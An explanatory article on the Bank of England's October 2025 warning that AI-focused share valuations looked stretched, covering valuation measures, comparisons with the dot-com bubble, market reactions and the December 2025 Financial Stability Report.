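# The Bank of England's October 2025 warning on AI share valuations

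## The Committee, its measures of share prices and its warnings before October 2025

On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England, the central bank of the United Kingdom, warned that share prices looked high, especially for technology companies focused on artificial intelligence (AI), and that a sharp fall had become more likely. The warning came from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system and acts to reduce them. The key sentence in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) (the October record) is "The risk of a sharp market correction has increased." A sharp correction is a large, sudden fall in asset prices. The Committee did not say how large the fall might be, when it might happen or how probable it was. It had warned of a sharp correction since at least March 2024, in wording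 that changed only slightly from quarter to quarter, so most of the news in October was that the risk had increased.

### What the Committee can and cannot do

The FPC was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the UK government had to bail out banks. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, the crisis showed that supervisors had focused on individual banks and not enough on the system that connected them. An interim committee started work in 2011, and the permanent one has had legal powers since April 2013. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, describe its main job as finding, monitoring and acting on systemic risks. These are risks to the stability of the UK financial system, or of a significant part of it, and they can start abroad.

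The Committee's twelve voting members are the Bank's governor, who chairs it, four deputy governors, the executive director for financial stability, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms) and five external members. A Treasury official attends without a vote. The chair has a legal duty to seek consensus where possible, and as of September 2024 the Committee had never needed to vote. The wording of its records therefore has to be acceptable to all members, which probably helps explain why it changes so little.

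The FPC's strongest power is the Direction, a binding instruction to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Directions can change how much capital banks hold to absorb losses, and can limit risky mortgages. Recommendations can cover more subjects but are less binding. The two regulators must comply or explain publicly why they will not, while other bodies, including the Treasury, have no duty to respond. In June 2014, for example, the FPC recommended that lenders limit mortgages of 4.5 times income or more to 15% of their new home loans.

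Each quarter the FPC also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold against their UK lending and other UK exposures. The Committee can raise the buffer rate when risks build up and cut it in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The neutral rate is about 2%, and the FPC cut the actual rate to zero when the Covid-19 pandemic hit. Because the buffer covers losses on UK exposures, the Committee looks mainly at UK debt and credit growth when it sets the rate. It warned about asset prices at all seven quarterly meetings from March 2024 to October 2025 but held the rate at 2% each time, so the warnings never required banks to hold a larger buffer.

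None of these tools sets share prices. The Committee's directions bind two British regulators, but the shares that worried it most trade in New York. It can only warn about American shares and use stress tests to check that UK banks would survive a fall in their prices. Bennett and colleagues count a public warning as an action because investors and lenders may respond by taking less risk. They also concede that, based on experience before 2008, "warnings and communication alone are not always enough".

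The FPC publishes a record after each of its four meetings a year. After two of them it also publishes a Financial Stability Report, a far longer document with charts and separate chapters on markets, borrowers and banks. In those quarters the record leaves the detailed market analysis to the report, as the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2024) did in November of that year. In the other two quarters the record alone gives the market assessment, and the staff briefing behind it is lighter and focuses more on what has changed since the last report. The October record is from one of these quarters, so its phrase "has increased" reads most naturally as a comparison with the previous summer.

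### How the Committee measures share prices

The FPC calls a valuation stretched when the price is high relative to earnings by historical standards. The simplest measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, which is a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. At a ratio of 20, investors pay 20 dollars for each dollar of annual profit. The ratio can also be calculated for an index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies.

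A price-to-earnings ratio based on a single year's profit can mislead, because earnings collapse in a recession and the ratio can shoot up just when shares are cheap. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE ratio, addresses this by dividing the price by the average of the past ten years' inflation-adjusted earnings. The inverse of a price-to-earnings ratio is the earnings yield, or earnings divided by price, which can be compared with the interest on a bond. The excess CAPE yield is the earnings yield implied by the CAPE ratio minus the inflation-adjusted ("real") yield on government bonds. The FPC uses it to gauge the risk premium on shares, which is the extra return that investors expect for holding something riskier than government debt. When the Committee calls risk premia "compressed", it means that this extra return has become small.

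The forward price-to-earnings ratio drops history altogether. It is the price divided by the earnings that analysts expect, usually over the next year.

Suppose an index stands at 6,000 and its ten-year average of real earnings is 150. The CAPE ratio is 6,000 / 150 = 40, and the earnings yield is 150 / 6,000 = 2.5%. If government bonds pay a real yield of 2%, the excess CAPE yield is 0.5 percentage points. If analysts expect earnings of 300 next year, the forward ratio is 6,000 / 300 = 20. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

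| Change to the invented index | CAPE ratio | Earnings yield | Excess CAPE yield | Forward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 20 |
| Ten-year average earnings rise to 200 | 30 | 3.3% | 1.3 points | 20 |
| Expected earnings rise to 400 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 15 |
| Real bond yield rises to 3% | 40 | 2.5% | −0.5 points | 20 |
| Index falls by a quarter, to 4,500 | 30 | 3.3% | 1.3 points | 15 |

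A rise in bond yields makes shares look more expensive on the excess CAPE yield even if prices and profits haven't changed. The CAPE ratio falls from 40 to 30 if the index loses a quarter of its value or if average earnings grow by a third, so a high valuation can also end without a crash if profits catch up. That takes time because the ratio uses a ten-year average of earnings. If a year with earnings of 300 replaces a year with 100, the average rises from 150 to 170 and the CAPE ratio falls only to about 35. The forward ratio falls as soon as analysts raise their forecasts, before companies have earned any more.

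The CAPE ratio can therefore make companies whose profits have grown fast look too expensive, while forward measures can make shares look reasonably priced when forecasts are too optimistic. The FPC faced a version of this problem in the November 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*. The excess CAPE yield on American shares had fallen below its levels of the early 2000s, but forward-looking measures derived from option prices put the risk premium nearer to its historical average. The Committee said that the more reassuring result depended on investors getting the strong returns they expected. The Bank's charts rank the excess CAPE yield against data that begin in 2006, so a reading near the bottom is low relative to a period that excludes the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. The comparison with that bubble appears only in the text.

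Concentration is the share of an index's total value that a few companies make up. The higher it is, the more the index falls when those companies' shares fall. If five companies make up 10% of an index and their shares halve, the index loses 5%, other things equal. If they make up 30%, it loses 15%. Everyone with money in a fund that tracks the index shares in that loss, including people who never chose to invest in those five companies.

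### How a fall in New York reaches a borrower in Britain

American companies account for well over half the value of the main world share indices, so a British pension fund that tracks one of them has most of its share money in the United States. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings on 4 and 8 April* (2025), the FPC said that very large flows of foreign money into US markets in recent years had left many investors with similar bets on rising American shares and a strong dollar.

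A fall in share prices would affect Britain most directly through these investors' losses. The FPC worries more about losses among investors who have borrowed. For example, a hypothetical fund might hold £500 million of shares, bought with £100 million of its own money and £400 million of loans. A 10% fall in prices would cost it £50 million, leaving £50 million of its own money behind £450 million of shares. To return to its original five-to-one ratio of shares to its own money, it would have to sell £200 million of shares into a falling market, which would lower prices further for other funds. Lenders can force faster sales through margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral when a position loses value.

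Funds in this position may also sell other assets, including UK government bonds (gilts). According to the December edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), hedge funds had borrowed close to £100 billion, net, against gilts by November of that year, and a small number of funds accounted for more than 90% of it. Banks finance much of this activity. In the report's July edition (2025), the FPC put banks' exposures to non-bank financial firms at over 20% of the banks' total assets.

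A market fall would affect ordinary companies through credit. Lenders usually respond to a fall by wanting a wider credit spread, the extra interest that a company pays compared with a safe borrower such as a government. A British company whose bonds or loans are about to mature has to replace them at the new price, perhaps with collateral that has lost value. In the June edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024), the FPC treated more expensive refinancing as one of two main ways a correction could affect the real economy, along with forced selling and its knock-on effects. The harm would depend on how much debt falls due. In June 2024 a large proportion of riskier corporate debt had to be refinanced by the end of 2025. By July 2025 only about 10% of the debt that companies had raised in markets was due over the following year. The refinancing risk therefore seems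 to have fallen, although the Bank had less information about companies that borrow privately.

### The warnings from 2023 to July 2025

The Committee was uneasy about American technology shares before it became concerned about AI. On 10 October 2023, Milliken and Jones reported for Reuters that the Committee thought some valuations looked stretched, "particularly for U.S. tech stocks", though they quoted no warning of a crash. On 27 March 2024 the Committee went further, writing that the risk of a "sharp correction" across many kinds of asset, including bonds and shares, "has increased" since the last quarter of 2023 (Bank of England, 2024). Its argument concerned growth, interest rates and geopolitics rather than AI. Investors were accepting less reward for risk even as defaults rose.

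In June 2024 the Committee, which had previously described an increase in risk, said that "the risk of a sharp correction persists". It now included optimism about AI among the reasons for the rise in American shares. The excess CAPE yield was close to its level in the early 2000s, though the ratio of prices to the previous twelve months' earnings was still below the peaks of that time.

Within weeks, share prices fell around the world. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 19 September 2024* (2024) says that weak American jobs figures on 2 August set off the fall. Disappointing results from AI-linked technology companies added to it, as did the collapse of a popular trade in which investors borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere. Funds that had bet on calm markets also had to sell. Most prices recovered quickly, but the Committee thought the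 episode confirmed that borrowed money could turn modest news into a large fall. The selling did not spread to government bond markets, where hedge funds kept their positions of about $1 trillion against US Treasury futures. The Committee attributed this partly to the better economic news that followed. It said that valuations had "quickly returned to stretched levels" and that markets "remain susceptible to a sharp correction".

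By the November 2024 report, the wording had become "vulnerable to a sharp correction". The S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq had just hit all-time highs after the US election, then given back some of the gain. An investor who had sold American shares because of the March warning would have missed those highs, which suggests that the phrase "has increased" is a poor guide to timing.

The spring of 2025 came closer to what the FPC had been describing. The S&P 500 fell by 10% between its mid-February peak and the end of March. On 2 April the US government announced large tariffs, and the index lost 12% by 8 April. The trigger was trade policy, not AI. The FPC met during the turmoil and judged that "the risk of further sharp corrections remains high". It also judged, in the same record, that the risk of another one "had risen". Hedge funds faced heavy margin calls but met them, in part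 because some had cut their positions beforehand. The Bank was surprised that US government bonds and the dollar weakened along with shares, since investors usually buy both in a crisis. The US government paused the tariffs on 9 April and market sentiment improved. UK bond markets had stayed orderly, but the FPC thought that conditions might have become more strained if the turmoil had lasted.

The August and April falls on Wall Street are good evidence for the forced-selling part of the FPC's account, but neither led to scarcer credit in the UK. That last step remained only a possibility, and both times prices returned to stretched levels within months.

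In July 2025 the Committee again called risky assets "vulnerable to a sharp correction". In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 June 2025* (2025), published the same day as the July report, it judged that the risk of sharp falls "remains high". This was its last wording before October, so when it said in October that the risk "has increased", it meant a rise from a level it already considered high. The Committee had used the same phrase in March 2024 and something close to it in April 2025, though in April prices had just dropped, while in October they were near record highs. In the October record, the Committee also singled out companies focused on AI as having the share prices that looked most stretched, which it had not done in any of its headline judgements since March 2024.

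## What the October 2025 record said and how it compared AI with the dot-com bubble

The Committee discussed share prices in three short paragraphs of the October record. Valuations had risen since the second quarter to near all-time highs, partly because American technology companies had reported strong profits. The largest of these companies had gained so much during 2025 that the top five companies in the S&P 500 made up close to 30% of it, more than at any time in the past 50 years.

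The Committee then compared two measures with the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in March 2000. The earnings yield implied by the CAPE ratio was close to its lowest level in 25 years, "comparable to the peak of the dot com bubble". The forward price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 was 25, high by historical standards but below its dot-com levels. The Committee did not call AI a bubble. It said that the prices of some technology companies implied high future earnings growth, and that because the index was so concentrated, anyone who held all of it would bear most of a fall in AI shares.

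Between June and October, prices and concentration rose and risk premia fell. The Bank of England reported no bad news about AI itself. The case that the risk had increased was therefore that shares had further to fall and investors were getting less for the risk, not that there was evidence a fall was close. The Committee wrote that the risk of a sharp correction "had increased" but, five paragraphs later, that the risk of sharp corrections "remained high".

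### Why the two measures disagree

The CAPE ratio uses earnings from the past ten years and the forward ratio uses forecasts, so the CAPE ratio is higher when profits are growing quickly. interactive investor's *Stocks seem expensive*, an undated article from a British investment platform, puts the CAPE ratio at 39. As a rough calculation, if an index trades at 39 times its average earnings of the past ten years and at 25 times next year's expected earnings, analysts must expect next year's earnings to be 39 / 25 = 1.56 times the average. The CAPE ratio leaves out that growth, while the forward ratio includes all of it, even though it depends on forecasts.

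Analysts' earnings forecasts had a mixed record. *The valuations of tech stocks* (2024), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, examined the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Their earnings tended to beat forecasts from 2011 to 2019, but by less from 2020 to 2024, when the forecast errors also became more scattered. For the rest of the S&P 500, forecasts were too optimistic. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, pointed out that analysts had been similarly optimistic in 2000, and that earnings then held up for a while before falling substantially.

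How far earnings fell in the 2001 recession depends on the accounting. In *The Shiller CAPE Ratio*, Siegel (2016) reports that the reported earnings of S&P 500 companies dropped by 55%, while corporate profits in the US national accounts dropped by only 24%. He attributes much of the difference to rules that made companies write down assets they had bought at bubble prices. An investor who had paid 25 times expected earnings would have paid 33 times actual earnings if earnings came in 24% below forecast, and 56 times if they came in 55% below.

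How far the forward price-to-earnings ratio was below its dot-com peak is also less certain than the Committee suggested. ETF Trends puts the S&P 500's peak ratio in 2000 at 25, the same as the Committee's figure for October 2025. Data providers use different earnings forecasts, so the claim that the ratio was below its dot-com level is reliable only if both figures come from the same series.

### What could set off a fall

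The Committee listed several developments that could lower AI valuations. AI might improve or spread more slowly than investors hoped, or competition might reduce profits. Shortages of power, data or commodities might delay progress. Conceptual breakthroughs might change how much infrastructure powerful AI needs, which would hurt companies that expect to earn money from building it.

Either slow progress or a breakthrough in AI could bring prices down, because a company that sells chips depends on AI succeeding and continuing to require huge numbers of chips. The Committee said there were also upside risks to valuations, but it didn't name any.

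AI was one of many risks in the record, and a sharp correction could have started with something else. A sudden loss of confidence in the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could cause a sharp fall in the price of dollar assets, including US government bonds. Government debt in advanced economies was 108.5% of annual output in 2024 and was forecast to reach 113.3% by 2030, and political deadlock in France and Japan was making it harder to reduce borrowing. Two American companies in the car sector had just defaulted. Both had borrowed heavily through complex, opaque arrangements from lenders with weak standards, and the Committee thought that defaults like these could hurt banks and credit markets at the same time.

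The Committee nonetheless kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%. British households and companies looked resilient, and household debt was at its lowest relative to income since 2001.

### The staff analysis of 24 October

Sixteen days after the warning, Bank of England staff published *All chips in!* (2025), a more detailed analysis of AI shares. It counts as AI stocks 30 companies in the S&P 500 that JP Morgan, an American bank, considers particularly affected by AI, including utilities and property companies as well as technology firms. These companies made up 44% of the index in October 2025, up from roughly 26% in late 2022, so their value had more than doubled relative to the rest of the index. A 25% fall in their shares would have taken about 6.5% off the index in late 2022 and 11% in October 2025, other things equal. The list probably exaggerates the trend a little, since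 anyone choosing AI stocks after 2022 would tend to pick companies that had already done well.

The AI stocks had a median forward price-to-earnings ratio of 31, against 19 for the broader index. The 19 appears to be a median too, which would explain why it is lower than the Committee's 25. A median is the middle company's ratio, regardless of company size, while the Committee's figure is for the index as a whole, where big companies count for more. For example, an index might contain five companies. Four are each expected to earn $10 million and trade at 19 times that, so each is worth $190 million. The fifth is expected to earn $40 million and trades at 31 times that, so it is worth $1,240 million. The median ratio is 19, but the whole index is worth $2,000 million and is expected to earn $80 million, which gives a ratio of 25.

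The staff used January 2025 as a natural experiment to show that AI news can move these prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The release challenged the belief that better AI would always need vastly more computing power. To separate the effect of this news from general market moves, the staff charted the shares of chipmakers, utilities, uranium producers and other groups against the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index with comparatively little exposure to AI. Shares in many companies lower in the supply chain fell. This supports the Committee's point about breakthroughs, but it is a single event. It is stronger evidence that investors can change their minds quickly than that such a fall would last, because share valuations were close to records again by October.

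The staff did not think that a fall in AI shares would necessarily do severe damage to the financial system, because until 2025 the boom had mainly involved shares rather than debt. If a company builds a data centre with its own profits or by selling shares, and the project fails, its shareholders bear most of the loss. A company that has borrowed owes the same amount whatever its shares are worth. If it defaults, the lender takes the loss, and a lender that has also borrowed may have to cut back on other loans or may fail.

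Shareholders can also borrow, sometimes without anyone noticing. The staff cited Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that had made large bets on technology companies through contracts with banks. It collapsed in March 2021 when it could not meet margin calls, exposing those banks to losses.

The AI boom was likely to rely more on debt in the future. The staff cited a forecast by the American bank Morgan Stanley that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. About $1.5 trillion of that would come from outside the companies building it, including $800 billion from private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks. Banks would be exposed through their loans to AI companies and to those funds. The staff expected the danger to grow if this borrowing took place.

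They also discussed the possible upside, which the Committee had not. If AI turned out to be as transformative as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and some other experts predicted, even October's valuations could prove too low.

### How close 2025 was to 2000

Figures in *Summary of Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (Zeng, 2023) show that the S&P 500 fell 48%, from a peak of 1,527 on 24 March 2000 to 801 on 4 October 2002, days before its final low. The Nasdaq, which had peaked two weeks before the S&P 500, lost 77%. The decline took about two and a half years, and was far larger and much slower than the falls of August 2024 and April 2025. The Bank's staff noted that the bust contributed to a mild American recession as businesses cut their investment.

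Profits were the clearest difference between the two booms. Federal Reserve vice chair Jefferson (2025) said in *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability* that many dot-com companies had little or no earnings, whereas the leading AI companies had established and growing profits. Fortune (2025) reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics had found far fewer technology and telecom companies making losses than in the dot-com boom. *Is an AI bubble forming?* (2025), by Robeco, an asset manager that sells funds, put the technology sector's forward price-to-earnings ratio at about half its March 2000 level. *Feeling Déjà Vu After 25 Years?*, by the index provider MSCI, found that technology had also contributed less to the market's recent gains than it did to those of the dot-com years.

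The scale of investment is harder to compare. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared how much investment had grown in each boom, and by that measure the AI boom was much smaller (Carrier Management, 2025). Three months later, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) compared the level of all investment in information technology as a share of output and found it broadly similar to the dot-com years.

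| Measure (United States) | Dot-com boom | AI boom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology sector's forward ratio | 58.7 (March 2000) | 30.4 (November 2025) | Robeco |
| Loss-making technology and telecom firms in the S&P 500 | 12% | 4% | Fortune |
| Technology's share of two years' market gains | 74% | 56% | MSCI |
| Growth in investment, as a share of GDP | 1.2% (1995–2000) | under 0.4% (since 2022) | Carrier Management |
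| Stock market value, as a share of GDP | 132% (2001) | 226% (January 2026) | IMF |

Robeco gives a ten-year average of 22.4 for the technology sector's forward ratio. If forecasts stayed the same, a return to that average from 30.4 in 2025 would mean a 26% fall in prices, compared with 62% from 58.7 in 2000. The potential fall was therefore much smaller in 2025, but still large enough to be a sharp correction.

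The last row of the table, by contrast, shows why a crash could do more damage than in the dot-com years. The IMF estimated that the American market might be overvalued by only about half as much as it was then, but the market had become much bigger relative to the economy. With the market at 226% of GDP, a 20% fall in share prices would destroy wealth worth about 45% of a year's output. At the 2001 level, it would have taken a fall of about 34% to destroy the same share.

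Jefferson said that more than 1,000 listed companies counted as dot-coms at the peak, while only about 50 listed companies were focused on AI. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the AI count comes from the holdings of one investment fund, which chooses what to include. Jefferson acknowledged that the count omits many newer AI companies because they are private.

Bond yields also made shares look somewhat better than in 2000. In December 1999 the ten-year US government bond yielded 6.45%, according to ETF Trends. The excess CAPE yield was negative in the late 1990s, meaning that safe bonds offered a higher real yield than shares did on their past earnings, according to interactive investor. In January 2025 the US government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.243%, the highest at such an auction since 2009, as Enna (2025) reported. A year later the figure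 was 1.940%, according to Tipswatch's *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS* (2026). A CAPE ratio of 39 gives an earnings yield of 2.6%, so shares were ahead by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Low bond yields did much more to justify high share prices in January 2015, when the same kind of bond yielded only 0.5%.

The two booms differed less in their financing than in their profits. Jefferson thought that both dot-com and AI companies had mostly used little debt, and Gourinchas also saw no "enormous links" through debt in October 2025. Much of the dot-com money came from investors who bought newly listed shares, while the AI money had come largely from the hyperscalers' own profits. Those profits were a more reliable source, but they would no longer be enough to fund the spending on AI.

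### Could profits justify the prices?

Staff at Italy's central bank approached the question from the other end. Albori, Nispi Landi and Taboga (2025), in *Is there a tech bubble in the US stock market?*, worked out how fast the earnings of large technology companies would have to grow to make their share prices reasonable. They used a dividend discount model, which values a share by adding up its future dividends after reducing each one for the wait and the risk. In the simplest textbook version,

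price = D / (r − g),

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which dividends grow for ever. If a share costs 40 times next year's dividend, r − g must be 1/40, or 2.5%. Investors who require 8% a year must then be counting on growth of 5.5%. If they require 9%, they need 6.5%.

Albori and colleagues ran a more elaborate model backwards in this way and estimated its settings from historical data to rely less on their own assumptions. They found that the growth needed was high but did "not seem implausible" given past experience and what might drive profits in future. Bank of England staff cited this result to show that the valuations were justifiable if earnings grew as much as required.

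The argument depends mostly on that "if". Campbell and Shiller (2001), in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, found that high price-to-earnings ratios in American data going back to 1871 had generally not been followed by faster earnings growth. The ratios mainly predicted changes in share prices, which suggests that high ratios have more often fallen because prices were weak than because profits caught up. The AI companies could be an exception, as their profits had grown fast, but the historical record gives the Committee's worry more support than the Italian study does.

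Prices can also be reasonable and still fall. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research about technological revolutions. At first a new technology is a risk for only a few companies, and investors can spread that risk by holding other shares. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, they can no longer spread the risk, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same profits. Prices may then drop even though the technology works, unless profits grow fast enough to offset the effect.

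### What the CAPE ratio can predict

Siegel gives a standard equation that links the CAPE ratio to the average yearly return on American shares over the following ten years, after inflation:

expected real return = 0.270 − 0.177 × log₁₀(CAPE ratio).

At a CAPE ratio of 39, the equation forecasts a return of about −1.2% a year, compared with a long-run average of 6.7%. At the peak of 43 in 2000, the forecast was −1.9%, and the next decade was poor. But the equation explains only about 35% of the variation in ten-year returns, and its forecasts can be badly wrong. In January 2015 the ratio was 25 and the forecast was 2.2% a year, but the S&P 500 roughly tripled over the decade to 2024, according to the BIS.

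Other estimates of the ratio's power vary widely. Morningstar's *P-CAPE* says the standard ratio explains 24% of the variation over the full period and 15% in more recent years. A 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues, summarised in Alpha Architect's *CAPE ratios and Long Term Returns*, gets 47% when it tests forecasts on later data. The figure rises to 58% if the ratio uses only the past earnings of companies now in the index.

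Very high and very low CAPE readings seem to be the most informative. In *Multiples for Valuation*, Estrada (2026) found a correlation of 0.51 between the CAPE earnings yield and real returns over the next ten years. The correlation was 0.66 in the top and bottom quarters of the data and 0.09 in the middle half. The October 2025 yield was well inside the bottom quarter. Estrada acknowledges that the evidence looks stronger than it is because the ten-year periods overlap. Only about 15 separate decades have passed since 1871.

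None of this helps much with timing. Campbell and Shiller presented an early version of their research to the Federal Reserve's board on 3 December 1996. Two days later Alan Greenspan, then its chairman, asked a now famous question in his speech *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (Greenspan, 1996): "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values"? He did not answer it, but said central bankers need not be concerned about a collapsing bubble unless it threatened the real economy. That is close to how the FPC sees its own job. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, had advised Greenspan not to discuss share prices in public at all, according to the R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*.

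Greenspan's speech had a dramatic effect on traders, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported, but it didn't last. The S&P 500 doubled before it peaked more than three years later, according to a letter to the Financial Times (reprinted in Central Banking's *Letter published in the Financial Times*). The peak was 1,527, so the index must have been at around 760 when Greenspan spoke. In October 2002, after the worst of the crash, it was at 801. Someone who sold on the night of the speech and waited for the bubble to burst would have bought back at a slightly higher price.

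## The reaction and the Bank's turn to AI debt, October to December 2025

In the October record, the Bank of England used the word "bubble" only for the dot-com years, but much of the press applied it to AI. The Guardian's headline was "Bank of England warns of growing risk that AI bubble could burst", according to the list of coverage in OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI-Driven Market Bubble Risk* (2025). Central Banking's *BoE warns of AI bubble in equity markets* and City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on ‘high risk’ AI bubble* also used the word. City AM reported that the current state of affairs was "comparable to the peak" of the dot-com bubble, but the Committee had made that comparison about one measure, the CAPE earnings yield, and had added that forward-looking measures were lower.

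Wise's *AI firms vulnerable to sharp drop in valuations, Bank of England warns* and Bloomberg Law's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025) stayed closer to what the Bank said. Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* gave the Federal Reserve's independence as much prominence as AI, and called the statement the Bank's "sharpest warning to date" about a slump triggered by AI.

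The word "bubble" matters because people usually use it when they think future profits will not justify the price, and the Committee had left that question open.

### Share prices after the warning

American investors could read the warning before Wall Street opened. Bloomberg Law's story is timestamped 11:52 UTC on 8 October, or 7:52 a.m. in New York. The S&P 500 then rose to a record close.

| October 2025 | S&P 500 close | Change | Nasdaq close | Change |
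|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | 6,715 | −0.4% | 22,788 | −0.7% |
| Wednesday 8 (warning) | 6,754 | +0.6% | 23,043 | +1.1% |
| Thursday 9 | 6,735 | −0.3% | 23,025 | −0.1% |
| Friday 10 | 6,553 | −2.7% | 22,204 | −3.6% |
| Monday 13 | 6,655 | +1.6% | 22,695 | +2.2% |

President Trump caused the large fall on Friday 10 October by threatening a big increase in tariffs on Chinese goods that day. He was responding to China's new controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. He softened his tone over the weekend, and on Monday the S&P 500 recovered more than half of the loss. The Bank's warning may have made some investors quicker to sell on Friday, but the closing prices give no evidence of it.

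That isn't surprising, since the Committee's figures on valuations and concentration came from market data that professional investors already had. Investors may pay more attention when an AI company's chief executive sounds doubtful. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Bank of England on AI mania*, credited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with setting off a fall in technology shares in August by using the word "bubble".

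### The argument over whether AI was a bubble

Hours after the Bank published its warning, the head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, said that valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier and that a sharp correction could drag down world growth, the news agency AP reported. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JP Morgan, told the BBC the same month that he was "far more worried than others" about a serious market correction in the coming years (*Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). His reasons were broader than AI and included geopolitics and government spending.

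The best reply to these warnings is that shares can stay expensive for years before they fall, as they did after Greenspan's warning in 1996. Georgieva and Dimon, like the Committee, gave investors no good way to tell whether a fall was close.

Others thought the comparison with the dot-com years was wrong. On 29 October Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that the highly valued AI companies had earnings, unlike many dot-com companies. Strategists at Goldman Sachs, an American investment bank, had argued earlier in the month that technology shares were not in a bubble yet. They said that profits explained most of the rise in prices, that the leading companies had strong balance sheets, and that a few established firms dominated AI, whereas many new competitors had entered the market in past bubbles.

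At a press conference on 2 December, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, gave what is probably the best answer to Powell. According to the transcript (Bank of England, 2025), he agreed that the AI companies had positive cash flows, and he hoped that AI would raise productivity across whole economies. But he said this was consistent with "still having a bubble", because investors could correctly expect large profits and still have paid too much. Suppose a share costs 40 times its earnings. If earnings then grow by 50% but investors become willing to pay only 20 times earnings, the price falls by a quarter.

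Bailey also responded to the point about established firms, saying that even if a handful of companies dominated AI, they would not all win, or win equally. Investors had spent the previous week debating whether Google was moving into Nvidia's business of making AI chips.

A few days before the Bank's warning, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, described AI as a kind of "industrial bubble" but said the spending on infrastructure would be worth it. Futurism's *Bricking It* quotes him as saying that the bursting of such a bubble "can even be good". On this view, investors lose money but society keeps the infrastructure they paid for, as it kept the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s.

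Bezos may be right about the technology, but his argument works less well for AI data centres than for cables. Chips make up around half of a data centre's cost, and nobody knows how soon they will need replacing. His argument also barely addresses who financed the investment. If banks did, credit may be scarcer for the rest of the economy, even as it benefits from cheap computing power.

Lichtenberg also reported a defence of the deals behind much of the talk of a bubble. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major buyer of its chips, so critics called the arrangement circular. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on 25 September that it was an "opportunity to invest" in a future giant. OpenAI would pay for its purchases out of fast-growing revenues and by raising more money from shareholders and lenders. The reliance on raising more money is a weakness in this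 defence, because a fall in AI shares would make that harder for OpenAI just when Nvidia's own shares were falling.

### The November dip

AI shares fell in November for reasons unrelated to tariffs. The Nasdaq dropped almost 8%, from 23,958 on 29 October to 22,078 on 20 November, while the S&P 500 lost about 5% from its late-October peak. Press reports attributed the fall to doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off, unease about how much companies were borrowing to fund it, and fading hopes of a cut in American interest rates. Powell was right that the companies had earnings, but the market fell on 20 November even though Nvidia had reported strong results the day before.

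The fall was small, and by the end of the month the S&P 500 was within 1% of its peak. A change in the market for company debt lasted longer. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises when investors become more worried about that borrower. Oracle, a software company, had borrowed heavily to build AI data centres. The yearly price of five-year protection on $10 million of its debt rose from under $40,000 at the end of July to about $120,000 in late November. The price for large, creditworthy American companies in general had hardly changed, so investors were worried about Oracle in particular rather than about company debt as a whole.

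### The December Financial Stability Report

The Bank of England included the Oracle figures in its Financial Stability Report of 2 December, which discussed debt much more than the October record had. The Committee now called valuations "materially stretched", especially for companies focused on AI, whereas in October it had said they appeared "stretched". The stronger wording followed a fall in prices. The report's market data ran to 24 November, only two trading days after the low point of the dip, and the Committee noted that risk premia had widened somewhat since October. It seems to have strengthened its wording because it had become more confident in its judgement, not because shares had become more expensive.

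One reason for that confidence may have been a new forward-looking measure. In October the forward price-to-earnings ratio had been reassuring because it was below its dot-com level. In December the Committee calculated an earnings yield from the earnings analysts expected over the next three years, then subtracted the real yield on government bonds. The result was close to levels "not seen since the dot-com bubble". This weakens the argument that AI shares look expensive only if you ignore future growth, because the measure already included three years of expected growth.

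The December measure doesn't contradict the October figure, because it falls when bond yields rise, while a forward price-to-earnings ratio is calculated without them. The report's box on AI (Box C) made a more modest comparison, describing the measure as at its most compressed in 20 years. That period begins in 2005, well after the dot-com crash.

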